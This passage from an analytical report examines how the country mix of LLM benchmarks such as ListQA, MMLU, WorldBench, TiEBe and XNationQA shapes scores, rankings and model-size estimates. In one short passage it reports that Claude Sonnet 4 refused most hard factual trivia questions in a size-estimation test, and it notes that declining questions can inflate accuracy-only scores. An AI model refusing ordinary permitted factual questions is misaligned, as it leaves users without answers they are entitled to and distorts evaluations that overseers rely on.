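| TruthfulQA | 7.6 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 83.3 |
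| SVAMP | 9.3 | 80.0 |
| WinoGrande | 6.0 | 77.2 |
| DROP | 78.1 | 72.3 |
| HellaSwag | 38.1 | 71.2 |
| BoolQ | 44.9 | 68.9 |
| MMLU | 26.6 | 66.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.8 | 47.3 |
| MedQA | 65.9 | 44.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.7 | 22.5 |

These figures cover conventions such as spelling and units, so they don't show which countries the questions are about. For example, "What color is the lion on Sri Lanka's flag?" uses American spelling but is about Sri Lanka. The three exceptions don't show that a benchmark is less American either. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions and MedQA contains medical ones, and American scientists and doctors also use metric units. The "American" label is also too broad in places, since people in India and Australia commonly use 12-hour times and British road signs give distances in miles.

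Spelling and date conventions can still affect a score when the grading is mechanical. Nayeem and Rafiei took answers that earned full marks on DROP, a reading test, and changed only their spelling or date format. The share that exactly matched a reference answer fell from 100 to 33.3 percent. The experiment used 12 pairs of answers, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Benchmarks graded by a model, such as SimpleQA, are less affected.

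### Where audits err

Software that finds names tends to work best on the kinds of names it was trained on. *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers Work Well on Global Englishes?* (2024) tested such programs on English text from different regions and found that most errors with personal names were in text from Asia. Most names in the training data were a first name followed by a surname, so a program could split "Chen Mei-hsiu" into several people. *Think Before You Link* (2026) warns that entity linkers, which match names to database entries, may also be less reliable for communities that Wikipedia covers poorly.

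Other errors add Western places that the text doesn't mention. *Leave no Place Behind* (Belliardo, Kalimeri and Mejova, 2023) found that standard tools wrongly favoured Western locations when applied to humanitarian reports. Training the tools on such reports made them more accurate and partly reduced the bias.

The errors don't always follow the divide between Western and non-Western countries. *Where on Earth Do Users Say They Are?* (2024) compared programs that identify the places people enter in their social media profiles. One of them, Carmen 2.0, scored 0.80 out of 1 for Nigeria and India, 0.73 for the United States, 0.40 for Spain and 0.27 for Japan, where another program scored 0.92. Raising every non-Western count by the same factor would therefore introduce new errors.

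An audit can overstate a country's share of a benchmark if its entity linker misses more names from other countries. Suppose a benchmark has 70 American and 30 Kenyan entities, and the linker finds 90 percent of the American ones but only 60 percent of the Kenyan ones. The audit would then count 63 American and 18 Kenyan entities, which makes the American share 78 percent instead of 70.

But missed names are unlikely to explain the main result. If StrategyQA's locations were distributed like the world's population, a linker would have to find American locations about 11 times as often as others for them to make up 31 percent of the locations it found. The figure for BoolQ doesn't depend on a linker, because the benchmark supplies its own Wikipedia articles.

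Linkers can also link fictional characters to real people. Kraft and colleagues' linker identified 480 humans in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 893 in SIQA, a test about everyday social situations. Most characters in these questions are fictional and have only a first name, so many of the links probably lead to entries for unrelated people or for names, and any countries attached to those entries are noise.

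Nwatu and colleagues reviewed 400 of their own records by hand and found that 187 had the wrong country. Often, the software had relied on the authors' affiliations, the language of the data or a passing mention. Stricter rules removed 177 of these errors from the final counts.

Many questions, such as one about the boiling point of water, aren't tied to any country. Kraft and colleagues found fewer than 100 entities in all of MMLU, a set of exam questions. It isn't always clear whether a question is tied to a country, because researchers disagree about what counts as an entity. *A Fair and In-Depth Evaluation of Existing End-to-End Entity Linking Systems* (2023) notes that many uses require linking general terms such as "athlete" and "gold" as well as names.

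Leaving out questions without an identifiable country can make a small part of a benchmark look like the whole. If 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have an identifiable country and 60 of those concern the United States, American questions make up 60 percent of the questions with a country but only 6 percent of the benchmark. Small counts are also a problem. Nayeem and Rafiei assigned just two captions each to China, India, Germany and Canada in RedCaps, one of the image collections they audited, so one more caption would have increased any of those countries' counts by half.

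## How the mix of countries changes a benchmark score

A model's overall score on a benchmark is the average of its accuracy on each country, weighted by that country's share of the questions. A different mix of countries can therefore raise or lower the score, or reverse the ranking of two models, without any change in the models.

### The score as a weighted average

If s is a country's share of the questions and a is a model's accuracy on them, the score is the sum over all countries:

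Score = Σ s × a

The question average counts every question equally, so each country's weight is its share of the questions. The country average replaces each share with 1 divided by the number of countries, so a country with ten questions counts as much as one with a thousand.

Suppose model A correctly answers 60 percent of questions about the United States and 30 percent of questions about everywhere else, while model B correctly answers 55 and 45 percent. If 78 percent of the questions are about the United States, A scores 53.4 percent (0.78 × 60 + 0.22 × 30) and B scores 52.8. If the two groups count equally, B leads 50 to 45.

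| US share of questions | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 31.2 | 45.4 | B by 14.2 |
| 31% | 39.3 | 48.1 | B by 8.8 |
| 50% | 45.0 | 50.0 | B by 5.0 |
| 56% | 46.8 | 50.6 | B by 3.8 |
| 75% | 52.5 | 52.5 | Tie |
| 78% | 53.4 | 52.8 | A by 0.6 |
| 90% | 57.0 | 54.0 | A by 3.0 |

The first row uses the US share of the world's population. The rows for 31 and 56 percent use the US shares that Kraft and colleagues found among the locations named in StrategyQA and BoolQ. The order flips at 75 percent because A is 5 points better on American questions and 15 points worse on the rest, so three American questions offset one of the others.

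Treating all other countries as one group is also a choice. If the test covers the United States and nine other countries, an average that counts each country equally gives the United States only a tenth of the weight, and B leads by 46 to 33. The right weights depend on what the score is meant to describe.

Changing the mix changes a model's score by the share of questions moved from one group to the other, multiplied by the model's recall gap between the two groups. Raising the US share from 50 to 78 percent adds 0.28 × 30 = 8.4 points to model A's score but only 0.28 × 10 = 2.8 points to model B's. A skewed test therefore raises scores most for models whose knowledge is skewed in the same direction.

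If one model is more accurate than another on every country, changing the mix of countries can change the size of its lead but not the order of the two models. The mix therefore usually doesn't change the ranking of a very strong model and a very weak one, but it may change the ranking of models with similar scores.

Scores that leave out unanswered questions are an exception, because the questions a model declines change the mix of countries it is scored on. Suppose a test has 50 American and 50 Kenyan questions, and two models each get 60 percent of the American questions they attempt right and 30 percent of the Kenyan ones. The first model attempts everything and gets 45 of 100 right. The second declines 40 of the Kenyan questions and gets 33 of 60 right, or 55 percent. The second model looks ten points more accurate, though it is no better on either country's questions. SimpleQA Verified's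 harmonic mean limits this advantage, giving the first model 0.45 and the second about 0.41.

### The cost of small groups

A country average prevents one country from dominating the score, but it gives countries with few questions as much weight as countries with many. If a model gets 30 percent of a country's 90 questions right, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 90), or about 4.8 percentage points. The standard error is the typical difference between the measured accuracy and the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. A 95 percent range extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true accuracy could be from about 21 to 39 percent. Halving the standard error would take 360 questions.

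The problem is worse when the 90 questions cover nine countries. If a test has 910 American questions and ten about each of nine other countries, and a model gets 60 percent right for the United States and 30 percent for each of the others, its question average is 57.3 percent, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Its country average is 33 percent, with a standard error of 4.4 points. The country average represents the ten countries more fairly, but its standard error is nearly three times as large.

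Reporting the groups separately can reveal differences that the overall score hides. If models A and B take a test with 780 American questions and 220 others, their results compare as follows:

| Questions | A's lead over B (points) | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| United States (780) | +5.0 | 2.5 |
| Everywhere else (220) | −15.0 | 4.6 |
| All (1,000) | +0.6 | 2.2 |

B's lead outside the United States is more than three times its standard error. The overall lead is well within the margin of error, so a reader could conclude from the overall score alone that the models are equally good. The calculation treats the two models' errors as independent, but models often fail on the same questions, which usually makes a comparison between them somewhat more precise.

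### ListQA

ListQA has almost the same US share as the invented example. The questions that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran call North American are all about the United States, since their counts by country include none about Canada or Mexico.

| Countries | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,049 | 77.9% |
| 15 countries with 119 or 120 questions each | 1,796 | 19.9% |
| 45 other countries, and general questions about a continent | 200 | 2.2% |

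The 15 countries in the second row include India, China, Brazil, Egypt and Germany. Their nearly identical counts suggest the makers set a quota for each. The last row includes three questions about Nigeria and one about Uganda.

The 44 question writers worked from Wikipedia tables, and each answer is a list of at least three items. One question asks which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film, a South African prize, between 2017 and 2022. The reference answer lists four films, and in a sample answer, a model named three of them and one film that had not won. A program matches each item in the model's list with one in the reference list, and a second model judges whether each pair agrees. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's items that are right and the share of the reference items that the model found. Both shares are three-quarters here, so the answer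 scores 0.75.

In tests without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 36.5 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 35.0. Africa has 285 of the 9,045 questions, or 3.2 percent. To close the gap, Claude Opus 4.7 would have to score about 48 points higher on African questions alone, or 1.9 points higher on American questions alone. A developer trying to move up this ranking would therefore gain very little from improving a model's knowledge of Africa.

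Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also found that models consistently did best on South America, North America and Europe, and worst on Africa and Asia. For most models, South America had the highest score of any region outside the United States. This is surprising if scores simply reflect how much English-language text there is about each country.

The South American result comes from only 180 questions, 120 of them about Brazil, so its standard error could be as high as 3.7 points. The agreement between models adds little evidence because they all answered the same questions. If those questions happened to be easy, most models would do well on them.

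The questions about South America could be easier because of their format or their topics. Every model did better on questions that ask only for a list of names than on those that also ask for details about each item. GPT-5.4 scored 44.5 percent on the simpler kind and 24.9 percent on the other, and its overall score implies that about 59 percent of the questions are of the simpler kind. If that share were 80 percent for one continent, GPT-5.4 would score about 4 points higher there without knowing any more about it. Every model also did best on travel questions and worst on lifestyle questions. The comparison by continent doesn't adjust for format or topic, so the South American score is weak evidence that models know that continent especially well.

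Egypt and South Africa supply 240 of the 285 African questions, so the African score measures little of what models know about the rest of the continent.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also calculated how much each continent contributes to the overall score by multiplying the continent's score by its share of the questions. North America dominates the result. When they left out North America and recalculated the shares, Europe and Asia together had about 70 percent of the weight. This removes the effect of the United States but doesn't weight countries equally, because the 15 countries with quotas still supply 90 percent of the remaining questions.

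Giving every country in ListQA equal weight would make the average unreliable, because the single question about Uganda would count as much as the 7,049 about the United States. Averaging over only the 16 countries with at least 119 questions is more practical. The United States would have 6 percent of the weight instead of 78, and the standard error would be at most about 1.1 points, compared with 0.5 when every question counts equally. The result would describe 16 countries instead of the whole world, but it wouldn't require any new questions.

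Reweighting can't fix the last problem, which is that all the questions are in English, while many facts about non-English-speaking countries appear mainly in local languages. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran warn that the regional gaps they found therefore reflect both what models know about a region and how well English sources cover it. Asking in local languages would reduce this problem, but models are less capable in languages with little training text. The high scores for Brazil and its neighbours, where most people speak Portuguese or Spanish, suggest that English coverage isn't the only influence, unless the South American questions were easier.

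### MMLU

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examined whether questions tied to particular cultures and places change the ranking of models. The paper studied MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, which developers often translate to test models in other languages. A question about US law or accounting is still about the United States after it is translated.

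Singh and colleagues took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in total, and recruited 200 annotators to label them. At least three annotators reviewed each question and marked whether answering it required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. A question received a label if at least half of its reviewers chose that label. 792 questions (28 percent) received at least one label. The researchers called these "culturally sensitive" and the other 2,058 "culturally agnostic".

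Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 64.5 percent were about North America and 20.4 percent about Europe. Western culture accounted for 86.5 percent of the culture labels, South Asian culture for 4 percent, and African culture for 1.1 percent. Of the questions on Western culture, 73.9 percent required knowledge of the United States and 8 percent knowledge of the United Kingdom.

These results show that an audit can miss cultural ties if it only counts named entities, since a question can depend on American accounting rules without naming an American person or place. The software that Kraft and colleagues used found fewer than 100 entities in all of MMLU, yet human reviewers tied more than a quarter of the sample to a culture, region or dialect.

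But most of MMLU isn't tied to a region. About 19 percent of the sample required regional knowledge, so questions about North America made up roughly 12 percent of it. A model that is 10 points worse on those questions loses about 1.2 points overall. That is enough to reorder models with similar scores, but the effect is much smaller than in ListQA.

Singh and colleagues tested 14 models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 42 languages. They ranked the models on all 2,850 questions and then on each part separately:

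| Questions used for the new ranking | Models that changed rank, average per language | Total places moved, average per language |
|---|---|---|
| Culturally agnostic (2,058) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Culturally sensitive (792) | 5.7 | 7.3 |

Most of the moves were therefore short, often just one place. The largest was five places.

The 792 culturally sensitive questions changed the ranking about twice as much as the other 2,058, partly because there are fewer of them. A model's score on the full sample is the weighted average of its scores on the two parts, so a model that scores one point above its full-sample score on the 2,058 questions must score 2.6 points below it on the 792 (2,058 / 792 = 2.6). The ranking on the smaller part will therefore usually change more, whatever the questions are about.

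A smaller version of the benchmark avoids this problem by using 200 questions of each kind per language. Singh and colleagues report that rankings were still less stable on the culturally sensitive half, particularly in languages with little training text. That comparison covered only seven models, so it is some evidence that culture has an effect, but not enough to estimate the effect precisely.

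The two parts also differ in subject. Science, technology and mathematics make up 45 percent of the culturally agnostic questions and 3 percent of the culturally sensitive ones. The humanities make up 10 percent of the agnostic questions and 56 percent of the sensitive ones. A model that is good at mathematics but weak in history would therefore rank lower on the culturally sensitive questions even if it knew every country equally well. Every question in one subject, Moral Scenarios, counts as culturally sensitive because the instructions refer to moral standards in the United States.

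On the full sample, the large models with public weights scored an average of 66.8 percent on culturally sensitive questions and 61.6 percent on the others. The researchers attributed the gap to easier subjects in the culturally sensitive part. In the smaller version with equal numbers of questions, models did worse on the culturally sensitive half. The study therefore shows that rankings depend on which exam questions a test contains, but it doesn't separate knowledge of countries from knowledge of subjects.

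### Estimates of model size

The mix of countries can also affect what developers and researchers conclude from a score. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI, uses factual accuracy to estimate how many parameters (weights) a model has when its developer keeps the number secret. A model can't deduce the year a museum opened from other facts, so it has to store the year. Specifying one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, and earlier research suggests that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that knows more such facts therefore probably has more parameters.

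The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, with 200 in each:

| Source of questions | Tiers 1–2 | Tiers 3–4 | Tiers 5–7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5 | 318 | 83 | 0 | 401 |
| Wikidata | 11 | 205 | 341 | 557 |
| Records of computer scientists | 0 | 86 | 259 | 345 |
| Written by hand or added from earlier versions | 71 | 26 | 0 | 97 |

Li asked GPT-5 for questions about eight regions in turn, including Africa, South Asia and Latin America. But four-fifths of GPT-5's questions ended up in the two easiest tiers, where most models get nearly everything right. The harder questions, which separate models better, are mainly based on Wikidata entities and researchers. Li selected the entities by type (such as universities, museums and bridges) and page views, and the researchers by number of citations. Li set no regional quotas for either group, and so controlled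 geography mainly in the questions that affect the results least.

Li also removed researchers with two-character Chinese names, because several people often share the same name. This filter probably removed more researchers from China than from most other countries.

It also missed many shared names. Benjamin and Lawrence, who checked the study's first version by rerunning its code, found that 86 of the 345 questions about researchers could refer to more than one established computer scientist. For example, four researchers with at least 50 citations each shared the name Zhendong Su. Some place names were ambiguous too. The expected answer to a question about Cape Simpson was "Greenland", but Alaska and Antarctica also have capes of that name.

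Li later removed 89 ambiguous questions, 59 of them because researchers shared a name, and the size estimates for individual leading models changed by less than 5 percent. Ambiguous names therefore seem to have had little effect on the estimates, although this doesn't show what would happen if the test included more researchers from China.

#### How six models set the difficulty

Li assigned questions to tiers using six reference models, ordered from smallest to largest as Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 32B, Qwen 3 235B, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Qwen models come from Alibaba and Kimi from Moonshot, both Chinese companies, while Gemini comes from Google. A question belongs in tier 3, for example, if Qwen 3 32B answers it correctly but Qwen 2.5 7B doesn't. Tier 7 contains questions that none of the six can answer. Li discarded about 15 percent of the candidate questions because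 a smaller model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which he took as a sign of ambiguity.

These rules could affect the mix of countries. If the Chinese models were trained on more text about China than other companies' models were, facts about China would tend to qualify for easier tiers than equally obscure facts about Brazil. The rule for discarding questions would also remove any question about China that Kimi K2.5 answers correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't, even if the question is clear. Estimating the size of these effects would require a count of the questions by country and tier.

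#### From accuracy to size

Li calculated each model's accuracy as the average of its seven tier scores, then compared the accuracy of 93 models with their published sizes. The best-fitting line is:

Accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. The slope of 0.159 means that a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 15.9 percentage points higher. To estimate an unknown size, Li solves the equation for N:

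N = 10^((Accuracy − 0.242) / 0.159)

| Accuracy | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 370 billion parameters |
| 70% | about 760 billion parameters |
| 75% | about 1,570 billion parameters |

Each extra five points roughly doubles the estimated size, anywhere on the line. The exact factor is 10^(0.05 / 0.159), or about 2.06. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-5.4, and its published size estimate is 2.2 times as large.

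If a model is 25 points more accurate on Western questions than on others, moving 20 percent of the test from one group to the other changes its score by five points. But this wouldn't necessarily change the size estimate, because if every model's accuracy fell by five points, the fitted line would fall by the same amount.

The size estimate is wrong only if a model's recall gap differs from the gap in the models used to fit the line. If its gap is 10 points larger than is typical for its size, moving 20 percent of the questions changes its score by 2 points relative to the line, and its estimated size by about a third. The gap would have to be 25 points larger than typical for the same move to change the estimated size by a factor of two.

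Errors of this size fall within the 90 percent prediction interval that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports, which runs from about a third of each estimate to about three times the estimate. But a mismatch between the test and a company's training data could shift the estimates for all of that company's models in the same direction, so comparing many models from two companies wouldn't average this error out.

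The way a benchmark scores refusals can matter much more than geography. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 percent. The newer model refused to answer 85 percent of the questions in tier 5, compared with 15 percent for the older one, and a refusal counts as zero. The line used to estimate a model's size from its score therefore puts the newer model at less than a twentieth of the size of the older one. Li treats such estimates as lower bounds, because a model may know facts that it declines to give.

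The scoring rule had a similarly large effect in the first version, which estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. That version subtracted points for wrong answers but, contrary to its description, counted any negative tier score as zero. Benjamin and Lawrence removed this floor along with 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions, and the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion. They took the drop as evidence that the method was unreliable, not as a better estimate of GPT-5.5's size. Li has since stopped subtracting points for wrong answers. The current estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

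According to the study's limitations section, the method assumes broadly similar training data across models, and differences in how companies select data add scatter to the results. The section doesn't discuss countries or regions. Li could check for a regional effect by fitting a separate line to the questions from each region. If a model's knowledge is spread across regions as it is in the 93 calibration models, every line should give roughly the same size for that model.

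## Measured gaps in what models know about different countries

A test that asks the same questions about every country has no composition skew, so any difference in accuracy must come from the models or the scoring. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) is such a test, built from World Bank statistics. On it, models from 2023 made errors about one and a half times as large for Sub-Saharan Africa as for North America. Tests about events, leaders and landmarks have also found gaps, but some are much smaller, and they don't always favour Western countries.

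### The same question about every country

WorldBench uses 11 national statistics, including population, unemployment, access to electricity, carbon dioxide emissions per person and women's share of seats in parliament. Each statistic covers about 200 countries, which makes 2,225 questions in total. Moayeri and colleagues put these questions to 20 models, including GPT-4, Gemini and small versions of Llama 2. Each prompt began with an example question about Switzerland and its answer, and told the model to reply with only a number. A program compared the reply with the World Bank's average for the previous three years, using this formula:

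Error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

Here, a is the model's answer and b is the World Bank's figure. If a country has 50 million people and the model answers 40 million, the error is 10 / 50, or 0.2. An answer ten times too high or too low has an error of 0.9, and no error can exceed 1. The formula measures relative error, so researchers can average the results for population, which runs into the millions, with those for unemployment, which is often below 10 percent.

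Across all models and statistics, the mean error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the smallest errors all had high incomes, and 13 of them were European. The 15 countries with the largest errors all had low incomes. The largest error for any country was nearly three times the smallest.

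The World Bank's North America region has only three members (the United States, Canada and Bermuda), so Bermuda has a third of the weight in its average. Moayeri and colleagues identified Bermuda as an outlier and also calculated medians, which extreme values affect less. The following figures come from a rerun with 19 of the models, without GPT-4:

| Group | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
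| North America | 0.325 | 0.190 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.331 | 0.227 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 0.390 | 0.326 |
| South Asia | 0.425 | 0.363 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.429 | 0.373 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 0.439 | 0.394 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.475 | 0.462 |
| High-income countries | 0.356 | 0.250 |
| Low-income countries | 0.497 | 0.498 |

The median error for Sub-Saharan Africa is 2.4 times that for North America, so outliers had made the gap look smaller. East Asia and the Pacific has the second-largest errors, even though it includes Japan, South Korea and Australia. Many of its other members are small island states, each of which counts as much as Japan.

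Even if a model knew every country equally well, chance would produce some gap between the best and worst regions. To estimate this gap, Moayeri and colleagues divided the countries at random into seven groups, measured the gap between the best and worst group, and averaged the results of ten such divisions. They did the same with four groups for comparison with the World Bank's income levels. The real gaps were far larger than the random ones for nearly every model. The comparison is more convincing for income levels than for regions, because they don't report the sizes of the random groups, and results for a region of three countries vary more by chance than results for a group of 30.

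Sub-Saharan Africa had the largest error for 15 of the 20 models, and high-income countries had the smallest error for 19. Errors tended to be smaller in countries with higher output per worker (a correlation of −0.40), but had little relation to total GDP (−0.19) or population (−0.14).

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

A model with no information about individual countries can still score well on some of these statistics. A model that answers "100 percent" to every question about access to electricity has an error of 0 for the many rich countries where everyone has electricity, and 0.5 for a country where half the population does. About half the people in Sub-Saharan Africa have electricity, so this model would show a gap of about 0.5 between that region and North America. Electricity is one of 11 statistics, so this would add about 0.045 to the average gap, almost a third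 of the 0.145 that Moayeri and colleagues measured.

The actual effect was probably smaller. On electricity, the best model had an average error of 0.058. If a model always answered "100 percent", its errors on the 48 Sub-Saharan countries alone would push its average above 0.1. Moayeri and colleagues also found the largest disparities in carbon dioxide emissions, renewable energy and unemployment, rather than in electricity. But a typical rich-country value could be a good guess for some of those too. Scoring a program that gives every country the same answer would show how much of the gap comes from such guesses.

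The example in the prompt may have encouraged them. A model that doesn't know a figure may choose a number close to the one it has just seen, and Swiss figures are closer to those of other rich countries. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test on the 15 models with public weights, using Colombia and Mali as the example instead:

| Example country | Mean error, North America | Mean error, Sub-Saharan Africa | Gap |
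|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.346 | 0.515 | 0.169 |
| Colombia | 0.356 | 0.485 | 0.129 |
| Mali | 0.379 | 0.466 | 0.087 |

Changing the example from Switzerland to Mali removed almost half the gap. It also made the Middle East and North Africa the region with the largest mean error (0.482). The gap in median errors fell by only about a third, from 0.305 to 0.204. Moayeri and colleagues describe the results as similar for all three examples. Western and rich countries did have an advantage with each example, but its size varied.

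Small mistakes on small values also produce large relative errors. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5. If the true figure is 15 tonnes and the model answers 14, the error is only 0.07, although the answer is ten times as far off in tonnes. This raises the errors for poor countries on emissions, but for rich countries on maternal mortality, which is very low there. An answer of 8 deaths per 100,000 births instead of 4 has an error of 0.5, while 450 instead of 400 has an error of 0.11. Errors rose as income fell for nearly all the statistics, so the formula is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

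Revisions and poor data could account for part of the gap, because official figures may be less certain for poor countries. In 2014 Nigeria updated its method for measuring GDP and raised its estimate for the previous year by 89 percent. A model that gave the old figure would have an error of 0.47 against the new one. Moayeri and colleagues found that their reference figures differed by an average of 0.056 from those for single years, but they didn't check whether this difference was larger for poor countries than for rich ones.

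Together, these results are good evidence that models from 2023 recalled statistics less accurately for poor countries, but weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because it depended heavily on a single example in the prompt.

### Recent events

Questions about events avoid most of these problems, because an answer is either right or wrong and guessing a typical value doesn't help. But each country needs its own questions, which may not be equally hard. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) draws on the news articles and other sources cited in Wikipedia pages that list a country's notable events in a given year. The model DeepSeek-V3 wrote questions and answers from these sources. The dataset has 17,370 English questions about events between 2015 and April 2025, covering 22 countries and a "World" category for events of global importance. Another 6,076 questions are translations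 into local languages, for a total of 23,446.

Almeida and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large. Twelve of the 22 countries trailed the United States by at least 20 percentage points. The largest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of Congo was among the countries furthest behind. Some events were too recent for some models to have learned about. When the researchers counted only events before 2023, nine countries still trailed by at least 20 points, and the largest gap was 40.

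The results for individual countries are much less certain than one would expect from the total number of questions. For events before 2023, the test has 2,222 English questions about the United States but only 31 about the Democratic Republic of Congo, 34 about Papua New Guinea and 43 about Germany. With 31 questions, a model's measured accuracy can easily be 18 points too high or too low. Having several models answer the same questions does little to reduce this uncertainty, as in ListQA.

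The length of Wikipedia's lists may also affect how hard the questions are. Its pages list 4,466 events for the United Kingdom and 65 for Papua New Guinea. A long list probably includes more minor events, which would make the average British question harder and cause the test to understate the gap. Almeida and colleagues didn't measure how well known the events were, so this is a guess.

Almeida and colleagues then compared the models' average accuracy on each country with national statistics from 2015. The Human Development Index (HDI) combines income, education and life expectancy. Correlations "by rank" compare only the order of the countries, while those "by value" also count how far apart their figures are.

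| Language and type of correlation | GDP | HDI | Years of schooling | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, by rank | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| English, by value | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Local language, by rank | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Local language, by value | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The paper's summary reports correlations above 0.7, but correlations by value are that high only in local languages. Accuracy fell most in Amharic and Tok Pisin, the languages used for Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea, which are among the poorest countries in the set. The higher correlations therefore partly reflect models' weakness in those two languages. In English, the correlations with HDI and schooling are moderate, and they are imprecise because there are only 22 countries. A measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true one from about 0.2 to 0.8.

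Population had little to do with accuracy in either TiEBe or WorldBench. Total GDP was the best predictor in TiEBe but a poor one in WorldBench, where GDP per worker mattered more. The difference may come from the type of fact tested. Large economies get more news coverage, whereas the World Bank publishes the same kinds of statistics for Tuvalu as for China.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found a similar link with wealth when models predicted opinions instead of facts. Their predictions were more accurate for countries with higher GDP per person and more internet users. GDP per person explained a modest 11 to 27 percent of the variation in error, depending on the model.

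### Leaders, landmarks and wars

Gaps can be much smaller when the questions concern very well-known people. Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a biography of each country's leader in 2015, in nine languages. GPT-3.5 translated the biographies into English, and a smaller model, Mistral 7B, split them into single facts and helped check each one against English Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, so a biography with 24 supported facts out of 40 scores 0.60. GPT-4's scores in five of the languages were:

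| Language | Africa | Americas | Asia | Europe | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.607 | 0.632 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.025 |
| Spanish | 0.624 | 0.641 | 0.627 | 0.640 | 0.017 |
| Swahili | 0.643 | 0.637 | 0.585 | 0.610 | 0.058 |
| Arabic | 0.493 | 0.559 | 0.485 | 0.522 | 0.074 |
| Chinese | 0.453 | 0.502 | 0.479 | 0.514 | 0.061 |

Shafayat and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was more accurate about North America and Europe. The English scores give little support for this, since Africa and Europe score the same. The Americas lead by 0.025, but scores for individual leaders vary enough that a difference of about 0.04 between two continents could arise by chance. The Americas also include more than 30 countries, mostly in Latin America and the Caribbean, so their high score isn't evidence of a bias towards the United States. The language of the biography mattered more than the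 continent. GPT-4 averaged 0.615 in English and 0.487 in Chinese.

The method could hide a gap because it measures the share of a model's statements that are right, not how much the model knows. A biography with 6 correct facts out of 10 gets the same score as one with 30 out of 50. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that the score also gives "attended a renowned university" the same credit as naming the university. A model could therefore write a short, vague biography of a leader it knows little about and still score well. The method could also exaggerate a gap, because a true statement counts as wrong if the leader's English Wikipedia article doesn't mention it, which is more likely when the article is short.

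XNationQA, the benchmark in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, covers less prominent subjects but only nine countries. Its 1,760 entries come from English Wikipedia lists of leaders, wars, national parks and UNESCO World Heritage sites. Each entry has one question, such as a leader's year of birth or the region where a park is located, with four possible answers. Four wordings in each of seven languages bring the total to 49,280 questions. The wrong answers are close to the right one, either another region of the same country or a year 5 to 10 years off.

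GPT-4 was the most accurate of the eight models in the main test. Its accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven languages, was:

| Country | Heritage sites | Leaders | Wars | National parks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96 | 81 | 80 | 93 | 87 |
| China | 85 | 63 | 94 | 86 | 82 |
| United Kingdom | 93 | 53 | 77 | 98 | 80 |
| India | 96 | 56 | 71 | 87 | 78 |
| Japan | 92 | 46 | 82 | 88 | 77 |
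| Spain | 93 | 55 | 59 | 83 | 73 |
| Germany | 80 | 59 | 78 | 67 | 71 |
| Mexico | 94 | 46 | 57 | 77 | 68 |
| Russia | 94 | 50 | 31 | 73 | 62 |

The United States scores highest, but the other Western countries have no clear advantage. The United States, the United Kingdom, Spain and Germany average 78 percent, and China, India and Japan average 79. The three Asian countries are among the world's largest economies, so their results fit the link with GDP in TiEBe better than a division between the West and everywhere else. Germany is an exception. It has a very large economy but a low score, partly because GPT-4 did badly on German sites and parks when the questions were in Russian.

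Some of these scores depend on very few entries. The published percentages imply that the Chinese questions cover only 11 wars and five national parks. The lists also differ in how obscure their entries are. Russia comes last because of its score on wars. Without that topic, its average would be 72 percent, ahead of Germany's 68. A country whose list includes many medieval wars will look less familiar to a model than one whose list has only modern wars.

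XNationQA chose its nine countries mainly by how widely their languages are spoken, and none are in Africa or South America. None are among the world's poorest countries either, where WorldBench found the largest errors. The benchmark is evidence against a general Western advantage, but it can't show whether models know less about poor countries.

### Quiz questions by continent

In a large set of quiz questions, models did worst on Europe. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, collected 8,640 multiple-choice questions in French from a website for quiz organisers. They call the benchmark TriviaRoomQA. They tested 30 models with public weights, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and used a Llama model to label each question with the continent it concerned. In a manual check of 100 questions, 92 percent of these labels were right. Averaging the published results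 over all 30 models gives:

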